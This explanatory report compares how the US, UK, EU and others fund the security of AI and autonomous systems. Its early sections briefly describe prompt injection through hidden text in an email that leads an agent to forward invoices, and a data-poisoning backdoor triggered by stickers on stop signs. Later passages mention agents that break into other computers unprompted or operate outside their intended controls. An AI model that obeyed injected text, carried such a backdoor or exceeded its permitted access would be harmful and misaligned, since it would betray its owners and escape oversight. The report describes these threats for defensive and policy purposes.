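# Investment in the security of AI and autonomous systems: how major economies compare

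## What counts as security investment for AI and autonomous systems?

Security investment for AI and autonomous systems is money spent on research, testing, staff, products and infrastructure to make those systems harder to attack or misuse. The systems include the large language models behind chatbots, AI agents (programs that plan multi-step tasks and carry them out using tools and accounts), and machines that act with little human direction, such as self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots. Governments, companies, investors and foundations all fund this work, and the amounts differ widely between economies.

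Research on AI security began before chatbots. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by staff of the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, traces the field to work on inputs that fool narrow programs such as image classifiers. Each of these programs did one bounded job, so an attack on it did limited damage. Today a single model may handle a company's customer service, software development and data analysis, so an attacker who compromises it reaches all three.

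### How attackers go after AI systems

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by programmers, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. The standard catalogue of these openings is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's aims, access and knowledge.

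Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. For example, a company's agent opens an email from a stranger that contains white text on a white background telling it to forward last month's invoices, and the agent forwards them. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's email as a single stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which instructions come from its owner.

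An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the data used to train a model. Suppose a developer collects pictures from the public web, and an attacker uploads thousands of photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The finished model classifies ordinary signs correctly and passes its tests. It mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the sign has a yellow sticker, so the attacker can cause the error by putting a sticker on a real stop sign.

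Theft of model weights is closer to ordinary espionage. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so an employee who steals a copy of the file has the model without having paid to train it. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the research and development behind such files costs billions of dollars, and they expect foreign intelligence services to make the files a priority. An attacker can also build an approximate copy without the file, by sending the model many questions and using its answers.

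An attacker can deceive a machine's sensors without touching the machine. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Remote takeover requires breaking into the system, for example by getting into a car through its wireless connection and sending commands to the brakes. The defences against takeover are mostly conventional (encryption, authentication, prompt software updates). This matters for the accounting because a carmaker will book them as engineering and never use the words "AI security".

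The catalogue keeps growing. In November NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, centred on attacks on agents.

### Four budgets under one label

Official and corporate budgets mix four kinds of spending, sometimes in a single line item. Only the first kind counts as security investment in this report.

| Kind of spending | Example | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | Stopping a thief from copying a model's weights | Yes |
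| AI safety | Checking whether a medical chatbot misleads honest patients | No, unless the same work also resists attackers |
| AI for cyber defence | A program that watches a bank's network for intruders | No |
| Military AI | Target-recognition software for an armed drone | No, apart from protecting the software itself |

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors, but an enemy can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems look alike but need different tools,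 and Lin and colleagues argue that funders who confuse them will misallocate their money.

A system can pass a safety test and fail a security test. For example, a car may drive faultlessly in traffic and still be vulnerable to hackers. One kind of failure can also lead to the other. A hijacked car can crash, and a model that too readily follows instructions in the text it processes is vulnerable to prompt injection.

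Misuse blurs the line between AI security and AI safety. Lin and colleagues class tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security failure. *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper from the Paris Peace Forum, a diplomatic forum, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, assigns misuse first to AI safety because the defences lie in the model's behaviour. Both positions are reasonable, and a research grant for resisting such tricks could appear under either heading. Here it counts as security because the user is deliberately defeating a safeguard to obtain a use that the developer forbids.

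Agents that misbehave without being prompted to are harder to classify. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, distinguishes control incidents, which originate from the AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to causes both. Preventing this is safety work under the definitions above, but the usual precautions, such as narrow access rights and a monitored gateway to the internet, also restrain an agent hijacked by prompt injection. Spending on these precautions cannot be divided between safety and security, so the total is only an upper limit on the security share.

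Politics has further blurred the distinction between AI safety and AI security. Early in 2025 the American and British governments began to present AI safety mainly as a security matter, as Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) described. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but a change of name does not in itself move money from one kind of work to another.

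AI for cyber defence is the category most likely to inflate a total, because the phrase "AI security" can describe it too. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 identifies three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and thwarting attacks that use AI. *AI Cybersecurity*, from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), makes nearly the same division. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, deals with attackers who use AI to refine malware and defenders who use it to find flaws in code. From the title, a reader could easily expect it to cover the cost of protecting AI itself. Gekker and colleagues include defensive cyber tools in their definition of AI security. That is sensible for a research agenda, but it would distort a budget comparison because a country could raise its score by buying better antivirus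 software.

A security purchase counts if it protects AI or autonomous systems. An AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities in the servers where an AI developer stores its model weights counts. The same tool at an insurance company counts only if the company uses it to check its AI systems.

Most military spending can be classified by asking whether it protects the AI or autonomous system itself. Autonomous weapons and targeting software don't count as security investment, however a ministry labels them, because they use AI for defence. Jammers that bring down hostile drones don't count either, because they protect sites such as airports rather than the drones. Hardening a military drone against takeover does count in principle, but defence budgets seldom show it separately.

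### Who pays, and for what

Governments pay for university research, technical standards and intelligence about hostile states, which a single company has little reason to fund. They also run AI security institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. An institute's budget does not necessarily pay for outside research. According to Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, Japan's institute tests models but commissions no outside research, while Britain offers one of the most developed sets of public grants in the field. Government spending on protecting the AI that governments themselves use tends to be counted under general IT costs, which makes it hard to identify.

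AI developers, the companies that train the models, spend on security staff, access controls, hardened data centres and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could privately finance defences against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years, but that defences against the best-funded states would take at least five years and require government help. The estimate deserves some caution because Irregular, which sells security services to developers and governments, disclosed that it could profit from the agenda's recommendations. But it does explain why governments end up paying part of the cost of protecting private property.

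Firms that deploy AI made by others rarely hold the model's weights. They buy filters for the model's inputs and outputs, tools that restrict what an agent may do, and outside audits. Makers of cars, drones and robots build much of the protection into their products.

Venture investors buy shares in the start-ups that sell these filters and audits. Start-ups advertise this funding, so it is easy to find, but it is hard to interpret because some of it will pay for salespeople. When an American fund backs an Israeli company whose customers are in Germany, it is also unclear which of the three economies has invested in security. Adding a start-up's research budget to the venture money that finances it counts the same money twice.

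Foundations make grants to academics and non-profit groups, often for research with no commercial buyer. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA found that most funders of AI safety and security research are American or British. Researchers elsewhere may therefore depend on foreign money. A national total can count grants by the donor's country or by the country where the work is done, and the two methods give different rankings.

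### From announcement to payment

Public funding passes through several stages, and press reports often give a figure without saying which stage it refers to. An announcement is a political promise and may include money already promised. A request is what the executive asks the legislature to provide. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme, often up to a spending limit, but does not provide the money. An appropriation makes money legally available. The agency then commits the money through contracts and grants, and spends it when the bills arrive, which can be years later.

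The United States keeps these stages unusually distinct. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of an AI security institute. Even if the bill became law, CAISI would still need an appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is closer to an appropriation, but its sums are recommendations that Congress still has to enact. In parliamentary systems the gap between request and appropriation is usually small, because the government has the votes to pass its own budget.

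An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The prime minister of Norland announces 500 million dollars for "AI security" over five years, an average of 100 million a year. For the first year, the ministry requests 90 million, and the legislature authorises up to 100 million but appropriates only 60 million. By December the agency has spent 40 million, including 25 million on AI tools for detecting intruders on government networks. That leaves 15 million for the security of AI systems. Sudland has announced nothing, but its standards agency spends 30 million a year on the security of AI systems from its ordinary budget. Norland has announced 500 million dollars more than Sudland, but Sudland spends twice as much on securing AI systems in the first year.

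Actual spending is the most accurate measure but the hardest to use, because accounts are published late and seldom itemise anything as narrow as AI security. For public money, appropriations are usually the best compromise. Comparing one country's appropriation with another's announcement is worse than using either measure for both countries.

Dividing a multi-year total by its number of years removes the crudest error, though a programme that starts small and grows will spend less than its average in the early years. Private figures should also be converted to annual averages where they cover several years. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA warn that their chart of foundation money mixes cumulative grants, pledges, multi-year programmes and single calls for proposals. If a foundation has granted 100 million over ten years and a company budgets 100 million for one year, the foundation's average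 annual spending is a tenth of the company's.

No official statistic measures this spending across countries. The standard international classification of government expenditure has headings such as defence, health and education, but none for AI security. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA found no shared map of research funding even for the narrower field where AI and cybersecurity overlap. GCSCC has drafted a metric that countries can use to assess their AI cybersecurity readiness, but it measures capabilities rather than spending. Every international comparison therefore has to combine budget papers, company filings, grant records and market surveys, which use different definitions and cover different years.

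Searching newer American budget papers only for "AI" will miss some spending, because the federal government is changing its terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to official federal documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By October a NIST centre, apparently the former CAISI, was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

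## How much do the American and British governments spend?

The American and British governments each fund a body that tests advanced AI models, and its budget is the closest either country has to a budget line for AI security. Congress gave the American body, CAISI, $10 million for fiscal 2026. The British AI Security Institute gets between £60 million and £80 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Both bodies also do safety work, so these sums are upper limits on what they spend on security. Both governments also fund AI security elsewhere, mostly within larger budgets that are hard to break down.

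### CAISI's money since 2023

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and turned it towards national security and foreign AI. Its appropriation stayed flat. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. (An American fiscal year runs from October to September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

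President Trump signed the 2026 funding act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year (fedbudgetguy, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*). The lawmakers' explanatory statement accompanying the act, quoted by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million without departing from the statement.

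CAISI's appropriation is small even by NIST's standards. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by the agency's budget and policy directors, shows that Congress put $405.3 million for local projects into NIST's research account in the same year, about forty times as much.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives a higher figure for 2026, about $15 million. It adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal computer systems. The loan was spread evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP counts it because it covered testing AI models and their safeguards, although the government made the loan before CAISI took on its present duties and for a narrower purpose.

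The $10 million and $15 million figures for the centre in 2026 are both correct. The centre could spend roughly $15 million that year, but this includes a loan, which does not raise what Congress provides each year. The $10 million figure is therefore better for comparison with another country's appropriation. Over its first three funded years, the centre had at most $40 million, including the loan.

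### The 2027 request and what Congress has done with it

For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress for nearly three times as much. IFP puts the request at $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. Gates and Szakal start from the same base but show an increase of $17 million, to $28 million. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because they state the increase to the nearest tenth of a million. They may be crediting CAISI with all of NIST's planned increase for AI, while the budget documents place $1 million of it elsewhere in the agency. The difference is too small to matter for international comparisons, but the $28 million figure is safer to use because it comes from NIST's own budget office.

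The base is also $1 million higher than the 2026 appropriation, perhaps because agencies usually adjust the base of a request for costs such as pay rises.

The extra money would pay for faster testing of the most advanced models, including for cyber and chemical or biological threats. It would also pay for studies of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and for assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. Some of this work, such as looking for a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model, is AI security, but estimating how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones is intelligence analysis, though it may help officials write export controls.

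CAISI's budget would grow while that of its parent agency, NIST, shrinks. Gates and Szakal put funding for NIST's laboratory programmes at $843.9 million in 2026, and the administration requested $729.2 million for 2027. The House bill would provide $725.4 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats describe as a cut of $119 million. That total covers all the laboratories and does not specify CAISI's share. If NIST gave CAISI the full $28 million from it, the other laboratory programmes would together lose about $136 million.

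The Senate was further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated its draft bill 12 November and marked it as preparation for markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The bill is worth $81.06 billion, and in the opening summary of its explanatory statement, the committee backs AI research at NIST in general terms.

Congress had therefore not settled CAISI's 2027 budget when the fiscal year began in October. Agencies have since run on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes both funding levels and protective language as unsettled in the session after the November elections. Stopgap laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so CAISI is probably still receiving $10 million a year.

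H.R. 9363, a bill that the House science committee advanced in June, would write the centre into law. Roll Call reported that it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is less than the president requested for fiscal 2027. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Brian Babin, who chairs the committee, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

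Obernolte repeated at a hearing in July that the centre probably needed close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more, because people able to test advanced models can easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop also reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment. The $100 million figure therefore has support in both parties, but the committee approved $20 million.

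### What a fully equipped CAISI would cost

Obernolte admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. IFP's estimate, the most detailed so far, is $26 million a year for a limited centre and $84 million for a fully equipped one.

IFP began with the jobs that the administration had assigned to CAISI, mainly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It sorted them into four groups and estimated the staff each would need, after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in bodies such as Britain's institute. For the equipped version the four groups cost:

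| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |

Each employee costs about $350,000 in this model. IFP took the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200, and multiplied it by 1.8, roughly the ratio of operating costs to salaries at NIST. The four groups cost $52 million in total. IFP then added managers and support staff, and a further 10% for overheads. To that subtotal it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The final figure of $84 million and these percentages imply a staff of around 185.

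Some of the assumptions are rough. IFP applies one salary to all staff, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It puts computing at less than $6 million a year, which seems low for a centre meant to test every important model continuously, unless developers provide access for free.

IFP is also an advocate. It signed a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent to House appropriators with more than two dozen other organisations, asking for more money for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). IFP checked the staffing in its estimate against the British institute, so the similarity between its $84 million and a British budget does not independently confirm the estimate.

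The difference between the two versions matters more for AI security than the totals do. A limited centre could run basic tests on new models, including for backdoors. According to IFP, it could not write AI-specific incident response into industry standards or actively help protect developers' intellectual property. Model weights are the most valuable part of that property, so the cheaper version leaves out some of the work that most clearly counts as AI security. Plans for research on backdoors and resistance to attack are modest even in the equipped version. IFP considers both to be open problems that many more people could work on, but it kept its staffing estimates low because people outside government can do much of the work.

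The $28 million request thus almost exactly matches the cost of the limited centre. The administration prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP describes as markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help.

CAISI can draw on money beyond its own appropriation. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI without a new law. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies can pay CAISI to run tests for them. A proposed law, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. These sources could provide a few million dollars quickly, but IFP does not think the smaller ones would pay for even a limited centre.

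### Other federal money

NIST spends more on AI than CAISI receives. ARI's letter counts CAISI's $10 million as part of the $55 million for AI research and measurement, which leaves $45 million for the rest of NIST. AI research and measurement includes NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but also studies of accuracy and interpretability that have little to do with attackers. The amount of the remaining money that goes to security is somewhere between zero and $45 million, and probably well below $45 million.

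The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, supports work on the security of AI and in related fields. In 2023 it announced a $20 million institute for AI in cyber defence, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, to develop AI agents that defend computer networks. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it ran with the foundation Open Philanthropy, funded AI safety research. Academics who study attacks on AI models have often received grants from the NSF's general programme for secure computing, which also funds work on encryption and privacy. Calculating a total for AI security would require reading the grant abstracts one at a time.

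The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has run programmes that closely fit the definition of AI security. GARD, which began around 2020, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model. The newer SABER programme assembles specialists to attack the military's own AI systems and find their weaknesses. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave prizes for programs that find and repair flaws in ordinary software, so it does not fit the definition.

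DARPA's spending could change the American total considerably. To show how modest its proposal is, IFP likens the $84 million for an equipped CAISI to the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project. The comparison is loose because such projects usually run for several years, but even spread over four years, one project of that size would cost $21 million a year, twice CAISI's appropriation.

The intelligence agencies' spending is even harder to assess. The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from foreign states, but the agency's budget is secret.

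Each year the programme known as NITRD publishes a supplement to the president's budget that sorts federal agencies' computing research by subject. It has one heading for AI and another for cyber security and privacy. A project on protecting models could go under either, next to much larger projects on building AI or defending networks, so the supplement does not show how much is spent on AI security.

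Two other items add little, although they look relevant. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, to protect advanced technologies from foreign adversaries. The bureau mainly enforces export controls, which stop companies from selling chips and other goods to certain buyers, and does not guard the servers where developers keep model weights. The June 2026 executive order that provides for a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle can assign work to agencies, but only Congress can appropriate the money to pay for it.

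Any estimate of total American spending is therefore largely uncertain. CAISI and the rest of NIST's AI work come to $55 million, only part of which is for security. DARPA and the intelligence agencies may well spend more than that on protecting AI systems.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain started with more money, giving £100 million in 2023 to a taskforce on advanced AI that became the institute later that year. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the department's 2025 settlement included £240 million for the institute.

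That review set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and capital budgets for four. The £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. In 2025 the institute said its funding was £66 million a year, which falls between the two. At the late October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is roughly $89 million, nearly nine times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, or six times its budget with the loan.

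By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Some try to break the safeguards that stop a model from helping criminals, which counts as AI security. Others measure how much a model knows about chemistry or how well it can act on its own, which is mostly AI safety. The £240 million covers both, so Britain may not lead by as much in funding security as it does in funding an institute.

Most of the grant money also goes to safety rather than security. The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and outside partners, pays for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. It is a safety fund by the definitions used here, although some of its work on controlling untrustworthy models would also help against a hijacked one. An £8.5 million government programme announced in 2024 dealt with the safety of AI across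 society. A £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, comes closer to security because it includes research on safeguards against misuse.

Britain's most direct spending on AI security research may be outside the institute. In November 2024 the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8.22 million, involving the intelligence agency GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre and several universities. The government publishes only a combined figure for its intelligence agencies, so GCHQ's spending on protecting AI is as hard to determine as the National Security Agency's.

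### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced a collection of AI measures. Dunya News published a Reuters report on them under the headline *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The headline overstates the security funding, because the $800 million (about £600 million) is the total for the whole package, which also includes a chip design academy, a prize for AI solutions to public policy problems and money for regional mayors.

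EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) separated the items more carefully. The listed sums come to £621 million, of which £415 million goes to four security programmes. But HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) uses the heading "AI Security" broadly, and most of the £415 million buys something else:

| Item | Amount | What it buys | Security of AI? |
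|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and medical countermeasures | No |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing of AI systems, research and technical standards | Partly |
| NERV Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | No |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents that defend networks, including a £25 million fund for British firms | Mostly no |

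Only the institute's £120 million, 29% of the £415 million, pays mainly for work on AI systems themselves. The biosecurity laboratory may protect the country from people who use AI to design a pathogen, but it does so by monitoring for the pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are neither public spending nor spending on AI security, and including them would inflate the package by a third.

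The Cyber Shield is harder to classify. According to SecurityWeek, teams of AI agents will look for vulnerabilities, repair them automatically and contain intrusions across government and private networks. This is AI for cyber defence, but an agent with permission to alter hospital or power-grid computers would also be an attractive target for prompt injection, so part of the £60 million will have to go towards securing the agents. The Treasury has not said how much. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, noted that it had also not said how far the tools would act without human oversight.

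Recent events probably encouraged the emphasis on cyber defence. Stan reported that in the week before the announcement, flaws in widely used web software had taken government websites offline across Europe. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had also disclosed that some public bodies had used AI to uncover 500 flaws that nobody had known about.

The Treasury did not say what period any of the four sums covers, so any annual figure is uncertain. By contrast, the same package gives £23 million over three years to an institute that studies the economics of AI. Earlier in the year, the UK government (2026) also promised £90 million over three years for general cyber resilience. The AI Security Institute's £120 million would add £40 million a year if it runs for three years, or £30 million a year if it runs for four.

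The Budget of 28 October confirmed the £120 million and the £165 million (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). By then the headline total had passed £700 million, partly because the chancellor, John Healey, had added £24 million for cyber security in public services and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will respond to incidents and detect AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Those systems include hijacked agents and agents that misbehave unprompted, so the £40 million pays for both security and safety. Counting all of the unit's money and all of the institute's gives £160 million, less than a quarter of the headline total.

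A promise in a British Budget is more dependable than an American budget request. If the £120 million comes on top of the earlier settlement and runs for three or four years, the institute will have between £90 million and £120 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the new £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the annual range is about $120 million to $160 million. The $28 million request for CAISI, if Congress granted it in full, would be between a sixth and a quarter of that. IFP described its $84 million centre as on a par with its peers abroad, but the October package has probably made that comparison out of date.

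## How much do the EU, China and other governments spend?

Outside the United States and Britain, the few known sums for AI security are small. The clearest figure is the European Union's €21.2 million (about $25 million) call for research on defending AI models from attack. Canada promised its AI safety institute an average of C$10 million a year, and Singapore's reportedly gets S$10 million, each worth $7 million to $8 million. India's allocation is worth less than $500,000 a year. China, Germany, France, Japan and South Korea all have institutes or networks that test AI, but they cannot be ranked without firm budget figures.

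### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act. This is the EU's main law on AI, and it obliges providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced models to protect them from attack. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office was due to gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. CAISI and the British institute have no such powers. Much of this enforcement has little to do with attackers, so only part of the Office's budget counts as security investment.

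The figure most often given for the EU AI Office's budget is €46.5 million. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison from the Centre for Future Generations, this was the Office's initial budget, and the Commission took all of it from existing budgets. The money was for setting up the Office and had no stated period, so comparing it with another body's annual budget would be misleading.

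Staff numbers are a better guide. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The commentary site veda.ng (2026) gives a lower total of more than 125, taken from the Office's web page in August, which may have been out of date.

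A Commission estimate for new posts gives a rough idea of what AI Office staff cost. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that would, among other things, make the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. According to the proposal's financial statement, which the Council of the European Union published, the new tasks need 53 full-time staff, 38 of them additional. They would cost €4.1 million in 2026, €7.7 million in 2027 and €8.2 million a year after that.

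The statement budgets about €188,000 a year for each permanent official and €101,000 for each contract agent or seconded expert. At those rates, the 40 people in the safety unit cost between €4 million and €7.5 million a year, and the whole Office costs between €14 million and €26 million. These estimates exclude computing and outside contracts. The lower figures are probably more accurate if contract agents make up as large a share of the Office as they do of the new posts.

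The European Parliament passed the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In July the EU AI Office (2026) advertised for more staff, and veda.ng counts about 40 posts, close to the 38 in the financial statement. But the Commission planned to pay for the new tasks by moving money within Digital Europe, the EU's programme for putting digital technology to use, so the AI Office gets more money without an increase in total EU spending.

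Christoph considers the Office badly under-resourced for its duties. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is about four times as many as the current safety unit has, and at the Commission's rates they would cost €16 million to €30 million a year.

Hiring may be an obstacle as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. At the time, the Office had still not appointed a head of its safety unit. Because the Office pays no salaries for unfilled posts, its budget overstates its spending in a year of slow hiring.

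The Office also pays outsiders to do research. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for technical help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Its six lots include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber capabilities, and loss of control over AI systems. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, puts the cyber lot at €2 million. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists the consortium's tasks as developing threat models and benchmarks and assessing advanced models.

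Most of this work counts as safety under the definitions used here. The contractors will probably also try to get past the models' safeguards, which counts as security, so the €9.08 million is only an upper limit on the security spending.

### European research calls

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has the closest thing to a pure AI security budget outside the English-speaking countries. Its 2026 cybersecurity call included €21.2 million for a topic called SecureAI. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026), the EU body that runs the call, asked for defences against poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and inputs designed to fool a model. It also asked for privacy techniques that would let governments and companies run AI on their own premises, so the topic is slightly broader than AI security.

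SecureAI was the largest of the call's three topics. Secure hardware and software development had €20 million, and cryptography had €15 million. HSD Foundation's *Horizon Europe 2026-27* (2026) puts the programme's total funding for cybersecurity research over the two years at around €130 million, so SecureAI accounts for about a sixth.

The €21.2 million averages €10.6 million a year over 2026 and 2027 if the EU offers no similar topic in 2027, and about €21 million a year if it does. Researchers will receive the money more slowly than either average suggests, because applications closed only on 15 September 2026, reviewers normally take months to choose the winners, and Horizon projects usually run for several years.

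Digital Europe's funding is harder to classify. In October 2025 it offered €15 million for "cybersecure tools, technologies and services relying on AI", within a call worth up to €50 million (European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *ECCC publishes new call for proposals under Digital Europe Programme* (2025)). The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Digital Europe* page, written for Dutch applicants, lists two purposes for this money: helping national response teams analyse threats, and improving the security of AI tools themselves. Applicants could choose either one, so the share for AI security could be anything from nothing to the full €15 million.

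Even €15 million would be less than 4% of the programme's cybersecurity funding, which is €390 million for 2025 to 2027 according to the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *ECCC to finance EUR 390 million in cybersecurity projects* (2025). Much of the rest supports general capacity. CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call* describes a round that is open until January 2027 and includes €20 million to help organisations build their defences and comply with EU rules. CADE names five such laws, including the AI Act. A small firm could use its grant to secure a chatbot or to encrypt customer records.

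### The Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a larger headline figure of €200 million from Horizon and Digital Europe by the end of the current EU budget period in 2027. The money covers both AI-enabled cyber defence and "the cybersecurity of AI", with no split between them. The Commission presents it as investment already under way, so the plan did not add €200 million to European spending. The plan gives no starting year, so an annual average cannot be calculated.

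SecureAI is probably part of the €200 million and would make up about a tenth of it. Adding all of the doubtful €15 million from Digital Europe would bring the identifiable share to 18%. Some of the rest may also go towards protecting AI. For example, three large Horizon projects due to start at the end of 2026 will develop AI that detects attacks on digital systems, including attacks on AI, and repairs the damage. However, their main purpose is cyber defence.

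None of the plan's nine key actions has a stated cost, and most of them are also about cyber defence. The most important exception is a new European capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027. The Commission notes that most of the leading third-party evaluators are based elsewhere, and it wants a European body that can check both what a model can do and how well its developer's safeguards work. Checking safeguards is AI security work. If the Commission funds the new body well, it could become the EU's nearest equivalent to the British institute's testing teams.

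Other items in the plan are less relevant than they appear. A planned "secure testing platform" will let hospitals, power companies and public authorities test AI tools for defending their networks. Participants will arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform may need little public money. A Grand Challenge will support AI that helps repair software flaws. The plan also mentions €100 million from the European Innovation Council Fund, which buys stakes in start-ups, but this money is for strategic defence technology, and only part of it will go to AI and cybersecurity companies.

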